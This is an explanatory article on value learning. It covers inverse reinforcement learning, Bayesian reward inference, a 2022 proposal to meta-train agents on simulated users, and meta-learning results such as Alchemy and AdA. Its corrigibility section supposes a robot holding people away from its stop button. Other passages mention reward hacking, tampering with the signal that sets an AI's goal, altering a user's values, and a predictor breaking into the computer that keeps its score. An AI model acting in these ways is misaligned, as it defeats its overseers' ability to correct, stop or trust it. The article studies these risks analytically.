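# Value learning by inference: can meta-learned agents work out what people want from what they do?

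## Background: inferring a person's aims from what they do

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system works out what people want from evidence, instead of pursuing goals that a programmer has written in. The evidence could be almost anything people do or say, but most of the technical work concerns behaviour. An agent called the observer watches another agent make a series of choices and infers the aims behind them. One version trains the observer on many simulated agents with different hidden goals, in the hope that the skill will carry over to people.

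### Why not just write the goal down?

Writing down a goal can go wrong even for small tasks. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The programmer wanted a clean floor but rewarded the robot for cleaning up dirt, which usually results in one.

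In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's suggestion to train a simple system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent system to produce as much of that emotion as possible. Soares points out that the intelligent system would score best by manufacturing enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. A programmer could require the emotions to come from real humans, and then forbid drugging them, but the system would still maximise the same count by the easiest method the rules allowed. The problem, he argues, is that the goal leaves out most of what people care about, and a strong optimiser will often push the omitted quantities to extremes.

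He compares specifying values to recognising cats in video. Hardly anyone could write the rule for recognising a cat by hand, but a trained system can do the task, so perhaps a system could learn values from examples too. He doesn't think this makes the problem easy. A system trained on examples that rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly might still learn that what is good is human-shaped objects that say they are happy.

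LessWrong's *Value Learning* entry credits Daniel Dewey with the original suggestion. Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that such agents pursue the reward itself, which doesn't match human goals. He proposed a value learner, which starts with a pool of candidate utility functions (rules that score outcomes) and a probability for each, which changes with experience. *Value learners & wireheading*, a later commentary, explains how such an agent chooses. The agent considers every possible future, scores each one by the candidate utility functions, weighted by the probabilities they would have if that future came about, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

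Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of his discussion, illustrates the difference from reinforcement learning with an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, whereas a value learner would treat it as evidence about something else, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence worse. One reader of the summary objected that the word is what creates the training example, so extorting it fits the data. Another replied that this depends on the AI's model. If the AI takes the word to be a consequence of an action's being good, forcing someone to say it doesn't make the action any better. The reply seems right, but it depends entirely on a model of how people's words and deeds arise from their values, and somebody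 has to supply that model. Dewey's definition has the same gap, since his agents work only if their designers specify what counts as evidence about the unknown utility function.

### States, rewards and planners

Researchers had already been filling that gap for one kind of evidence, observed choices. An example helps explain their terms. Ana walks home from the station every evening. At the first corner she can cut through the park or go along the high street. Her *state* is everything that matters to the choice, such as which corner she is at and whether it is raining. Her *actions* are the turns she can take. A *reward function* represents what she wants by giving each combination of state and action a number, perhaps plus 3 for a stretch under trees and minus 1 for every minute of walking. Her *policy* is the rule for what she does in each state, such as cutting through the park when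 it's dry and taking the high street when it's wet.

Ana looks ahead, so the reward of the next step alone doesn't settle her choice. What matters is the *value* of an action, which counts its later consequences too:

$$Q_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_r(s',a')$$

The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the value of acting as well as possible from the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. States, actions, transition probabilities $p$, rewards and the discount factor together form a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential choice.

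The *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including biases and mistakes. A flawless planner always picks the action with the highest value, but Ana's doesn't. When she is on the phone, she follows the crowd down the high street, even on evenings when she would have liked the park better. An observer sees only her walks home, and someone with exactly her tastes but a different planner would walk home differently.

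### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. As Russell posed the problem in 1998, the observer gets measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Without knowing what the agent could sense, the observer may misread its behaviour. If Ana walks up to a locked park gate and the observer doesn't know that she couldn't see the lock from the corner, it may conclude that she wanted to reach the gate itself rather than enter the park.

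Economists had reached much the same problem earlier and by a different route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces their work from Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices to John Rust's 1987 extension to choices over time, and shows that economics and inverse reinforcement learning ended up with nearly the same mathematics.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell, gave the first algorithms in 2000. Two of them assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. All three run into what Ng and Russell called degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell broke the tie by preferring rewards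 under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to get an answer, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to favour the wide-margin reward.

The observer must also assume something about the planner to infer the reward from the policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) lists three standard assumptions: the agent is exactly optimal, it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, or it chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. Most of what follows uses the third assumption.

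### Keeping several hypotheses alive

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical IRL problem holds too little information to justify a single answer. They proposed that the observer keep a probability for every candidate reward function and update it by Bayes' theorem. With $D$ standing for the observed states and actions,

$$P(r \mid D) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, r).$$

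The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of reward function $r$ after seeing the evidence. $P(r)$ is the *prior*, its probability beforehand. The product is the probability that someone with reward $r$ would have acted as the observed person did. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices is valid only if the person's policy stays fixed. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person is trying to collect reward rather than exploring. Ana would break both assumptions in her first week in the neighbourhood, when she is trying out routes.

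Outside knowledge enters through the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably carry negligible reward, and one that favors a few high rewards and many low ones if the person is heading for some goal. They also proved that when the agent is optimal and its policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so that algorithm had an implicit prior.

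The remaining ingredient is $P(a \mid s, r)$, and here the usual choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* model:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_r(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_r(s,a'))}$$

The person is more likely to choose better actions, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly she favors better actions. When $\beta$ is zero, she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, her probability of picking the best action approaches one.

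Suppose the observer entertains just two hypotheses about Ana. Under the first, the park is worth 2 more to her than the high street; under the second, the high street is worth 2 more than the park. The priors are equal and $\beta$ is 1. If she prefers the park, she takes it with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 0.88. If she prefers the high street, she takes the park with probability about 0.12. She takes the park. The posterior for the first hypothesis is then

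$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88.$$

If she takes it again the next evening, the sum becomes $0.88^2 / (0.88^2 + 0.12^2)$, or about 0.98. Had she taken the high street on the second evening instead, the two choices would have cancelled and left the observer back at 0.5. The speed of all this depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Posterior after one park walk | After two |
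|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

The walks are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how reliable the observer assumed Ana to be before seeing the walks. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) reduce the dependence on this assumption by also putting a prior on the reliability parameter and inferring it together with the reward.

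This formula is used partly for convenience, but there are also arguments for it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average. In Rust's derivation, the decision maker maximises her reward exactly, but part of that reward comes from passing influences that the observer can't see. If those influences follow a certain bell-like distribution, her choices look random to the observer in the way the formula describes. The same formula therefore covers both a person who makes mistakes and a person with private reasons, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to correct the mistakes. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that real people depart from the optimum systematically, as with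 loss aversion, and random noise doesn't capture that.

The model is used for much more than demonstrations. With only two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers use to learn rewards from people's comparisons of two outputs, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Jeon and colleagues extend the model to choices that people didn't intend as information. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can treat the act as a choice of stopping over whatever it was about to do. This inference can fail if the robot is wrong about which options the person had. For example, if the park was closed for repairs that evening, Ana's walk down the high street is no evidence about her tastes.

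Exact calculation is rarely feasible, because the observer must solve a planning problem for each reward function it considers. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sampled reward functions, moving in small steps from one candidate to the next and re-planning only when the best policy changed. They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated agent. One had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the optimum, and the other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The estimated rewards were substantially closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir could measure this because they had generated the true rewards themselves, whereas a person's true rewards are not available for comparison.

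### Predicting, knowing, and acting on what one knows

An observer can predict Ana's route without learning what she wants. It could copy her policy by recording that she takes the park on dry evenings, and it would do well until the park closed. Knowing her reward would help then, because the canal path is a good substitute if she goes for the trees, and the high street is if she goes because it's quick. Rawat and Rust give an economic example. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little history from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues inferred what Danish car owners prefer and then computed how they would behave under other tax rates. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality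 by 16 to 24 per cent.

Good performance doesn't prove that an agent knows the reward either. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an apprentice can do nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. By contrast, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred rewards from agents that acted suboptimally and found policies that served those agents' preferences better than the agents' own behaviour had. The chance to improve on people's behaviour is the main reason to infer rewards rather than imitate people, since an imitator would copy their mistakes too. This works to the extent that the assumed planner correctly separates mistakes from preferences.

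Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent that must commit to one policy while uncertain about the reward function does best to optimise the average reward function under its posterior. After Ana's first walk, the park is ahead by $0.88 \times 2 - 0.12 \times 2$, or about 1.5, so an assistant choosing for her should choose the park. But inferring Ana's reward doesn't make an assistant pursue it. Soares compares this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and go on using contraceptives untroubled. A system could infer what Ana wants and use that information to sell her things, so its designers have to make it pursue her reward as a separate step.

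### Where meta-learning comes in

All the methods so far need someone to write down a prior and a planner. Another way to get both is *meta-learning*, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns a new one quickly from little evidence. Here each task is a simulated agent with its own hidden goal, and the collection of agents, with their goals and planners, is the *training population*. After watching enough of them, an observer might learn to approximate the Bayesian calculation above without being given a formula or a value of $\beta$. But someone still has to choose the goals and planners in the population, and Ana may not behave like any of the simulated agents when she walks home.

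## The proposal: train agents to work out and serve one another's values

The clearest statement of the idea is an informal forum post from spring 2022. Its author had seen researchers train agents to pursue goals in virtual worlds, and suggested training them to discover and serve one another's goals instead. The agents would practise on simulated companions before meeting people, since the designers know the companions' goals but nobody can look up a person's.

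### The scheme step by step

The scheme starts with a virtual world that can hold many kinds of task. The post's example is XLand, the 3D environment from DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), where software generates many different worlds and games. *Building agents that know how to experiment* explains that a goal in XLand is a logical formula made of simple conditions. For example, in hide-and-seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay unseen.

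The designers put a *user*, a simulated agent with a built-in reward function, into this world. They also add a *predictor*, which has no access to that function. The predictor watches the user, may interact with it, and acts in the same world. Training repeats this with many users and goals, each time adjusting the predictor towards whatever scored well.

The score has two parts. The post describes them only in words, but one way to write them is

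$$\text{score} = -\,\text{error}(\hat r, r_0) \;+\; \lambda \sum_t \gamma^t\, r_0(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $r_0$ is the user's reward function at the start of the encounter, $\hat r$ is the predictor's guess at it, and $a_t$ is both agents' actions at time $t$. The first term rewards the predictor for an accurate guess. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards it for bringing about what the user wants.

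The author added the second part because a predictor rewarded only for accuracy might do terrible things to become more accurate. It might, for example, dissect people's brains to find out what they would have wanted. One critic thought that any direct reward for prediction was a mistake, even alongside a reward for serving the user, because a powerful system could learn a lot about someone by simulating them in every sort of situation, and most possible situations are unpleasant. The author replied that the predictor's score depends on fulfilling the user's values as well as predicting them. That doesn't quite meet the objection, since the first part still rewards the predictor for gaining knowledge that helps nobody.

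Dropping the first term would meet it. The predictor would then infer goals only as far as doing so helped it serve them. The scheme would become an *assistance game*, in which two players share one reward that the person knows and the assistant must infer. *AssistanceZero*, from 2025, trains assistants on such games.

The choice of $r_0$, the user's *initial* reward function, matters too. Imagine a simulated Ana who gets 2 from walking through the park and 0 from the high street, but the park gate is stuck. The predictor could free the gate, or it could change Ana's reward function so that she gets 2 from the high street. If the score used her final reward function, both would earn 2, and changing her might be easier. Under her initial reward function, freeing the gate earns 2 and changing her earns 0. Killing her also earns 0, whereas a score based only on whether she complains would not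 penalize it.

A drawback of this rule is that people sometimes want their tastes to change, but a predictor trained this way earns no points for helping Ana learn to enjoy opera unless her initial reward function already favours learning it. The rule also determines only what earns points. A trained agent may not pursue what its training selected for, just as the people in Soares's example who use contraceptives don't pursue what evolution selected for.

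The author's hard case is a user who, like Sisyphus, rolls a rock up a hill again and again, but enjoys it. A predictor that inferred that the goal was to get the rock to the top could vibrate the rock at the summit so that it kept arriving. The author wanted the simulation to discourage this, except for users who would be happy with the vibrating rock and had only lacked the means to do it. Both kinds of user roll the rock in the same way until the vibrating option exists. To teach the predictor the difference, the designers would have to include users who care how things happen as well as users who care only about results, and give the predictor some way to tell them apart.

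In the last step, the predictor would encounter humans and use its practised skill to estimate their values. The author left open whether it would watch people, talk to them, read what they write or do all three. Its estimates would then guide its further learning about the world.

### What Go does and doesn't show

The case for trying this is based on the board game Go. Brute-force search and hand-written strategies had failed at Go for so long that many experts thought computers would never master it, but by 15 March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had soundly beaten the Korean master Lee Sedol. Its developers did not specify whether it should control the centre, capture stones or build in the corners. It first learned to predict the moves of human masters, then played against itself, and training favoured the variations that won.

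The author noticed that common arguments against learning values would also have ruled out AlphaGo. AlphaGo won even though nobody could write down what a good Go player does. A small error in what it had learned about strategy might also have seemed fatal, since a single stone on a board of 361 points can decide a game.

The author anticipated the obvious reply that Go is hard to win but easy to score, whereas human values come with no score. The proposal therefore scores the predictor against goals that the designers wrote themselves. Go is then decent evidence that a network could learn to infer *simulated* goals, even if nobody can say how to do it, but much weaker evidence that it could learn to infer real people's goals. If the predictor infers that the real Ana walks through the park for the trees, and she actually goes for the quiet, nobody has the correct answer to check the inference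 against. Ana can object, but her objection is one more piece of behaviour that the predictor has to interpret.

A better analogy came up in discussion of the proposal. OpenAI trained the controller of a robot hand in many simulations with different physical parameters, and the controller then worked on a real hand. This example at least includes the move from simulation to reality. But the engineers could watch the real hand to check that it was doing its job, and there is no equally direct way to check that a system has correctly inferred what Ana wants.

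Game-playing programs also turned out to be less reliable than their victories suggested. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that superhuman systems such as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, meaning an opponent can seek out the rare situations they handle badly. Even without an opponent, a predictor that is right about nearly everything may well find an outcome it has overrated if it searches hard for the one it rates highest.

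The author accepted that the predictor's estimate of human values would be imperfect, and hoped to use it safely by not maximising it. One existing idea is a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the policies with the highest expected scores, say the top 5 per cent. The author noted that such a system might give up too much value, pick a catastrophic policy by chance, or modify itself into a maximiser.

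### The stop button

The author's other main argument is about *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A robot with a stop button is making tea. If finished tea is worth more to it than being stopped, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If being stopped is worth more, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to behave so badly that somebody else does. Setting the two values exactly equal would be fragile, because the balance would break as soon as the tea was worth a little more or less than expected.

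Suppose instead that the robot's reward is whatever its owner values. She would rate a useless robot poorly, so it doesn't press the button itself. She wanted tea, not a fight, so it doesn't provoke her into pressing the button either. The author also expects her to prefer a robot that lets her stop it over one that resists.

That last step needs more than a robot that cares about her values. It also needs the robot to read a press correctly. Say the robot thinks it 90 per cent likely that carrying on is worth 1 to her and 10 per cent likely that it is worth −5. The expected value is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$, so it carries on. Then she reaches for the button. If the robot believes that she would do so 5 per cent of the time when all is well and 90 per cent of the time when something is wrong, the probability that all is well falls to

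$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{1}{3},$$

and carrying on is now worth about −3. It should let her stop it. But if the robot thinks that she presses buttons at random, as a toddler might, the press tells it nothing. Carrying on is still worth 0.4, and the robot has a reason to hold her off. Under the proposal, the robot gets its beliefs about button-pressing from the simulated users it trained on, so the argument works only if those users press stop buttons for roughly the reasons people do.

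The author also expected training to teach caution. A predictor loses points whenever it damages something the user values, including while it is still working out what that is. It would therefore score better by watching before acting and avoiding damage it can't undo. A sceptical reader of the post thought this could be very useful. But whether training teaches caution depends on how many things the users care about. If each user wants only one thing, such as a block in a corner, the predictor can smash everything else without losing points, and it will learn that users don't mind the damage.

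### How this differs from plain IRL

In plain IRL, designers give the observer a hand-written model of how people choose. Under the proposal, they still need such a model to build the users, but they use it only to generate training data. The trained predictor could also learn which movements count as choices, something plain IRL usually takes as given.

The assumption remains, though. If the designers make every simulated walker choose with $\beta = 2$, a well-trained predictor will draw the same conclusion from Ana's first walk as if someone had specified that value directly. The advantage is that a population can mix many values of $\beta$ and many planners that nobody could write as a simple formula, such as ones that forget, get bored or follow crowds. One defender of the scheme conceded that, like IRL, it requires someone to specify a good model.

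The scheme also resembles approval-directed agents, which do whatever they expect a human overseer to approve of. Here simulated users replace the overseer, so the predictor can get far more feedback than people could give.

### An older claim that nobody knew how

Five years before the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, published on the explanatory website Arbital, that nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule for extracting human values from observations of humans. He allowed that such a rule might be short even though the values themselves may be enormously complicated. But he said nobody had written one down, even for a modest task like making one strawberry with nanotechnology and then stopping, with few side effects.

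One obstacle is tampering. Suppose an AI must pursue goal A if a future signal from its programmers reads 1, and goal B if it reads 2. If A is easier to achieve, the AI has an incentive to force the signal to 1. Even if the AI doesn't tamper, the people who control the signal make mistakes.

He also considered letting the AI learn the rule for identifying values, which is close to what the 2022 proposal recommends, but he gave two reasons for doubt. First, the only idea available was to set up a channel that signals correct answers and search for a program that fits it, and fallible humans would control the channel. Second, unless the learned rule was compact and readable, nobody could be confident that good behaviour in development would continue afterwards. For example, the rule "Something good just happened if the humans smiled" might pass every small-scale test.

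The proposal makes progress on the first problem, but only during training. In training, the correct answer is the user's built-in reward function, which no human has to report and no ordinary action in the virtual world can change. The second problem remains because the learned rule is spread across a neural network's weights. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody could specify goals in terms flexible enough to describe the physical universe. "Few side effects" has no exact meaning in a laboratory. Simulated goals avoid this difficulty only because the simulator supplies a small vocabulary, so a goal like "see the opponent" has an exact meaning in XLand.

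The post suggested testing a predictor by having it reproduce the user's neural network. This would be a demanding test of prediction, but a perfect copy of Ana would include her habit of following the crowd when she's on the phone, without marking it as a mistake. We also have no record of a human's weights to compare the answer with.

### Has anyone built it?

Nobody appears to have built the full scheme, from a varied population of simulated users through to contact with humans. Researchers have built parts of it, including observers that predict the behavior of unfamiliar agents and assistants that serve goals they aren't told.

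A related but longer and more ambitious paper, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, is also only a proposal. It would raise agents in simulated societies and have panels of human judges score how well each one serves the others. The agents wouldn't know they were in a simulation and wouldn't be trained on the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. In the final test, an agent that has won control of its world must choose between dying to resurrect everyone else and keeping power for ever. The designers could also copy the losing agents out of the simulation and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in. Replacing the written reward function with human judgement allows for values that nobody can write down, but it again depends on the fallible humans who worried Yudkowsky.

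Readers of the 2022 post raised several objections that bear on the rest of the subject:

- Would a predictor that watched a smoker who wants to quit conclude that she wants to go on smoking and complain about it?
- How much can an observer learn by watching, and when does it have to interact with the person?
- Does it need to read people's books and articles to interpret them as they would wish?
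- Would a skill learned on simulated agents carry over to humans, or would badly designed agents teach it strange lessons?
- Could a predictor be clever enough to model people and still be safe to train?
- What would correct its errors after training, when no built-in reward function supplies a score?
- Would it still serve people once it could do things that were impossible in the simulation, such as breaking into the computer that keeps its score?

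## How meta-learning produces agents that infer hidden rules

The 2022 proposal assumes that practice on enough different tasks can turn inference into a general skill. Most of the evidence for this comes from games in which the agent must infer a hidden rule rather than another agent's goal. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent that trains in many different mazes learns to explore a maze it has never seen, while one that trains in a single maze learns the way through that maze.

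### How the training works

The usual method is *memory-based meta-reinforcement learning*. It needs a neural network with two places to keep what it learns. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they change slowly. The *memory* holds what has happened in the current game, and it changes at every step. Training goes like this:

1. Draw a task at random from a large collection in which the hidden rules differ from task to task.
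2. Let the network attempt the task several times. Each attempt is a *trial*. The world returns to its starting position between trials, but the network keeps its memory.
3. Adjust the weights towards whatever would have earned more reward over all the trials together, and wipe the memory.
4. Repeat with a new task, often millions of times, and then freeze the weights.

Remembering the answer to one task doesn't help much, because the next task has different rules. Training instead stores a procedure for learning about new tasks in the agent's weights, while the agent's memory holds what it has learned so far. Keeping the memory across trials also makes exploration worthwhile, since a poor result on the first trial is acceptable if it improves the next five. Once the weights are frozen, everything the agent learns about a new game goes into its memory.

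### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Ortega and colleagues show what this procedure aims at, starting with a network that only has to predict what it will see next. Write $\theta$ for the hidden rule of a game and $\tau = x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the sequence of observations. The designers draw $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$, and the game then produces $\tau$ with probability $P(\tau \mid \theta)$. The network assigns the sequence a probability $\pi(\tau)$ by predicting one observation at a time. Its penalty is the *log loss*, $-\log \pi(\tau)$, which is small if the network thought the actual events likely and grows without limit as $\pi(\tau)$ approaches zero. The average loss over the training games is

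$$\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\,\bigl[-\log \pi(\tau)\bigr] \;=\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log \pi(\tau),$$

where $P(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) P(\tau \mid \theta)$ is how often the sequence turns up in training, whichever rule produced it. This splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log \pi(\tau) \;=\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau) \;+\; \sum_\tau P(\tau) \log \frac{P(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}.$$

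The network can't affect the first part. The second part is never negative, and it reaches zero only when $\pi(\tau) = P(\tau)$ for every sequence. So the best possible predictor reproduces the frequencies of its training games. Bayes' theorem then gives its prediction for the next observation, once it has seen the earlier ones:

$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

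The network averages the rules' predictions, weighting each rule by its posterior probability. It isn't given a list of rules, their frequencies or Bayes' theorem. It learns the weights from the sampled training games, because among games that open in the same way, each rule appears in proportion to its posterior probability.

Suppose a game has a lever and a lamp. Under rule A, pulling the lever lights the lamp half the time. Under rule B, it lights the lamp every time. The designers use rule A in 80 per cent of the training games and rule B in the other 20 per cent. The agent pulls the lever in a new game and the lamp lights. In 1,000 training games, this would have happened in 400 of the 800 games with rule A and in all 200 games with rule B. The posterior for A is therefore

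$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

A different training mix would have led the agent to a different conclusion from the same lamp:

| Share of training games with rule A | Posterior for A after one lit lamp | After three in a row | Predicted chance, after one, that the next pull lights it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
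| 50% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Each agent is right about the population it was trained on, which the designers chose. More evidence usually shrinks the difference between agents. After ten lit lamps in a row, even the agent from the 80 per cent population gives rule A a probability of less than half a per cent. But if two rules always produce the same observations, the posterior stays at the training share however long the agent plays. This matters much more when the hidden rule is what a person wants.

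The rule must also have been in the training mix. Ortega and colleagues assume that it was. Their mixture $P(\tau)$ includes the term $P(\theta^*)P(\tau \mid \theta^*)$ for the true rule $\theta^*$, so the predictor's extra log loss over a whole game, compared with a predictor that knew the rule from the start, can't exceed $-\log P(\theta^*)$. This limit is about 1.6 for a rule that governed one training game in five and about 13.8 for a rule that governed one in a million, which is still modest in a long game. If the rule never appeared in training, there is no limit.

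### From predicting to acting

An agent that acts has to decide what to find out as well as what to expect. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) treats the whole problem as a single game in which the agent's task is permanently hidden. If nothing else is hidden, the best agent needs only the current state and the posterior over tasks, so two agents with different histories but the same posterior should act alike from the same state.

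They therefore gave their agent a separate *belief network* to estimate the posterior. During training, the designers know which task they drew, so they can use log loss to score the network's estimates against the right answer. By the same argument as before, a flexible enough network will come close to the true posterior. After training, it no longer needs the answers. The predictor in the 2022 proposal would learn in much the same way, with a simulated user's reward function as the answer.

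The theory describes the best possible network, which training may not find. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the theory with two conditions: the network must be able to represent the Bayesian predictor, and training must converge fully. It also cites Mikulik and colleagues, who found in 2020 that trained networks did reach the Bayesian optimum in prediction and decision problems. In 2021, a more complicated game gave a very different result.

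### Alchemy: an agent that ignored its own evidence

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built a game, *Alchemy*, to test whether agents infer hidden structure. The player has three stones and twelve potions, and scores by dipping the stones into potions to make them valuable, then dropping them into a cauldron. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, and the chemistry changes after every ten one-minute trials.

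Some regularities hold in every chemistry. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects. An agent that has seen a red potion make a stone larger can therefore work out what a green one does without using one. Through meta-learning, an agent should learn such regularities over many chemistries and use them to identify the current one quickly.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, so they could also build an *ideal observer*, which tracks every chemistry still consistent with the evidence and plans accordingly. They compared it with two strong learning agents, VMPO and IMPALA, and with a simple policy that uses potions at random until a stone reaches its top value.

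| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry from the start | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| Random potions | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scored almost as well as the oracle, so a player that reasons well loses very little by starting without knowing the hidden rules. The trained agents did about as well as random dipping. VMPO scored 155.4 after a billion training episodes in a purely symbolic version of the game, so problems with vision and motor control don't explain the agents' poor performance.

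Wang and colleagues then found that VMPO's actions produced enough evidence for an ideal observer to narrow down the chemistry. But the agent used as many potions in its tenth trial as in its first, and a model that ignored the opposite pairs fitted its choices better than one that used them. When the researchers gave the agent a list of the chemistries still possible, its score in the symbolic game rose dramatically, so it could use this information but had not learned to infer it.

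The researchers also added side tasks during training, such as counting the stones and potions of each kind and naming the chemistry. In the symbolic game, agents trained this way played nearly as well as the ideal observer without any extra help at test time. This suggests that the network had been capable of much better play all along, but training on reward alone had not produced it. The result is a serious reason to doubt that skill in inferring goals will emerge just because it would be rewarded, though it also suggests that supplying the right answers in training can help.

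### AdA: more tasks, more memory and a curriculum

Two years later, DeepMind had much more success with a larger version of the method. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), its Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, an extension of the virtual world that inspired the 2022 proposal. The new version allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks.

Much of the variety comes from *production rules*, which set how objects change when they interact. A rule might make a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come near each other and a purple cube appear in their place. The designers can show the agent a rule, hide it completely or hide part of it. They might hide one of the objects, or show which objects matter but not whether they have to touch, be close or do something else. The agent then has to experiment, and a wrong combination may destroy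 an object it needs. AdA does receive the goal, in coded form.

In training, AdA had one to six trials at each task, and each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The team then froze AdA's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks. It improved with more trials on over 80 per cent of them. In one task, where combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear, AdA tried different combinations in its early trials. Once it found one that worked, it repeated that combination faster and more reliably.

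The team also compared AdA with trained human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. On most of them, AdA's scores rose with practice at least as steeply as the humans'. The humans complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing learning speed is more informative than comparing total scores. XLand had no ideal observer like Alchemy's, so AdA's results show that it adapted quickly, but not how close it came to the Bayesian optimum.

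Three ingredients mattered a lot:

- **Memory.** An ordinary recurrent network, which must compress the past into a fixed-size summary, failed to adapt. Adding attention, which lets a network look back at stored moments, recovered most of the performance of the Transformer that the team eventually used. Longer memories helped further.
- **Curriculum.** Most randomly drawn tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything. Selecting tasks near the limit of its ability worked much better than drawing them evenly.
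- **Variety.** Networks that trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks beat networks of the same size that trained on 200 million. The larger network gained more from the larger pool.

If an agent's implicit prior comes from the games it trained on, as in the derivation above, then a curriculum also changes that prior, according to which games the agent found difficult. The designers choose how games are selected but no longer choose the mix directly.

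One of AdA's failures also fits the theory. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

### Games with unstated goals in 2026

Language models now do something similar. Their weights stay frozen while they play, and what they learn about a new game stays in their *context*, the text and images they can currently draw on. But they weren't trained on a designed distribution of games with known frequencies, so nobody can write down their prior.

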